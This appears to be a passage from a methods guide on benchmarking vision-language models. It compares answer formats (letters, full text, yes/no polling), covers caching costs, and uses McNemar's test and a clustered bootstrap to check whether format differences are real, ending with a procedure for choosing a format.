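The evaluator must also decide whether to use the probability of an option's letter or of its full text. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two across 22 text-only models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, average accuracy was 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with full text. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a description, it was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with full text.

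Hallmen and colleagues found that averaging 16 sampled written replies per image produced about the same agreement as the ordinary written list, and much less than probability scores did.

### Choosing the format that suits the model

*FindIt* gives each model the box format it handles best, and VLMEvalKit lets a model's own prompt override the benchmark's. Both approaches avoid penalising a model for an unfamiliar format, but the best format for a model can change with the test. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026), a Llama model gave invalid replies more often with codes than with labels on one dataset (14.0% versus 8.2%), but less often on another (6.5% versus 8.3%).

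Choosing a format separately for each question is riskier. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to do this, and it improved accuracy, but its input included the position of the correct answer, which a fair test would have to withhold. Picking the better of two results afterwards is even worse, because a model that guesses on yes/no questions would be right in at least one of two formats 75% of the time if its guesses were independent. Liu and colleagues report both the share of questions that a model solves in at least one of four formats and the share it solves in all four, which shows how much the score depends on the choice of format. GLM4-9B solved only 12.1% in all four before they trained it on several formats.

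### Switching to polling and what it costs

Polling limits format failures, but it also changes the question, so the evaluator has to make sure the new question still covers everything the score measures. When Hallmen and colleagues scored only whether an emotion was present, plain yes/no answers raised agreement with an individual expert from 0.215 to 0.380, close to the 0.388 between two experts. When they scored intensity from 0 to 7, the same answers lowered agreement from 0.425 to 0.362, because a yes does not indicate how strong an emotion is. Asking for a digit for each emotion solved this, and on a sample of 500 images the printed digits scored 0.472, compared with 0.413 for the written list.

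Polling replaces one query per image with k queries. For the emotion portraits, k is 40, so 2,500 images require 100,000 queries per model. Each query can be short because the evaluator needs only the probabilities of the first token, but unless the queries share the image processing, the model has to process the same portrait 40 times.

A cache can remove most of this repetition. A model can store the intermediate results for each token in a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, stored image states this way for follow-up questions, though their purpose was to study attention. If an image takes up 1,000 tokens and each question 30, then the model must process 41,200 tokens for 40 separate queries without a cache, but only 2,200 with one. The image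 has to come before the question, because a different question at the start of the prompt would make the stored results useless.

How much computation a cache saves depends on what the queries share. In per-image polling with one question per photograph, each image appears only once, so a cache at most avoids reprocessing the repeated instructions. In the hybrid format, where every query shows all the photographs, a cache cuts the image passes for a set of six photographs from 36 to six.

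Some evaluators save processing by asking for several answers together. VLMEvalKit, for example, has a "pack" setting for a video benchmark that puts all the questions about a video into one query. The other questions can then interfere with each answer.

### Testing whether two formats really differ

If polling gets 136 of the 200 sets right and the joint format gets 120, the gain of 8 points could still be chance. The evaluator should compare the two results for each set:

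| | Polling right | Polling wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Joint answer right | 108 | 12 |
| Joint answer wrong | 28 | 52 |

McNemar's test uses only the sets on which the formats disagree. If neither format were better, each would win about half of those 40 sets. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two win counts divided by their sum, (28 − 12)² / (28 + 12) = 6.4. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that polling scores higher. If the counts had been 68 and 52, the scores would still be 136 and 120, but the statistic would be only 2.1. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, it is more reliable to calculate the probability exactly, as for a series of coin tosses.

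The test assumes that the items are independent. Sets that share no photographs usually are, but the three verdicts within a set are not, because they share a description and, in the joint format, a single unreadable reply makes all three wrong. If results within a set have a correlation of 0.5, 600 verdicts carry only as much information as 300 independent ones, and treating them as 600 independent verdicts will too often make chance differences look significant.

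The bootstrap, a method based on repeated random sampling, can account for this. The evaluator draws 200 sets at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The sample includes all the verdicts in both formats for each set drawn. The evaluator calculates the difference between the formats, repeats the procedure about a thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

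The right unit to draw is the largest group of items that share a source. Hallmen and colleagues drew whole images for the portraits, but for a set of photographs in which each of 171 people appears 12 times, they drew people and kept each person's photographs together. Osaka and colleagues also drew whole images. They compared conditions only within a single run because a model's written reasoning can differ between runs. They note that their intervals do not include that variation, so measuring it requires repeating the runs.

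### A procedure for choosing a format

1. State the ability that the score is supposed to measure, including whether it involves comparing images.
2. Fix the parser, the extractor and its version, and the treatment of unreadable replies before looking at any scores. Save the raw replies so that others can score them again.
3. Run the joint format and polling on the same pilot sample, and keep those images out of the final test. With 100 sets, a valid-reply rate of 80% is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction, which is enough to detect a serious problem.
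4. Read the rejected replies and try the remedies that leave the question unchanged, such as a better parser or a higher length limit. Then compare the two formats set by set.
5. Report the results of both formats, each with its strict score, conditional accuracy, valid-reply rate and possible range.
6. Use polling for the main test only if comparing images is not part of the ability. If it is, keep all the images in the prompt and ask for one verdict at a time, or keep the joint answer and constrain its form.
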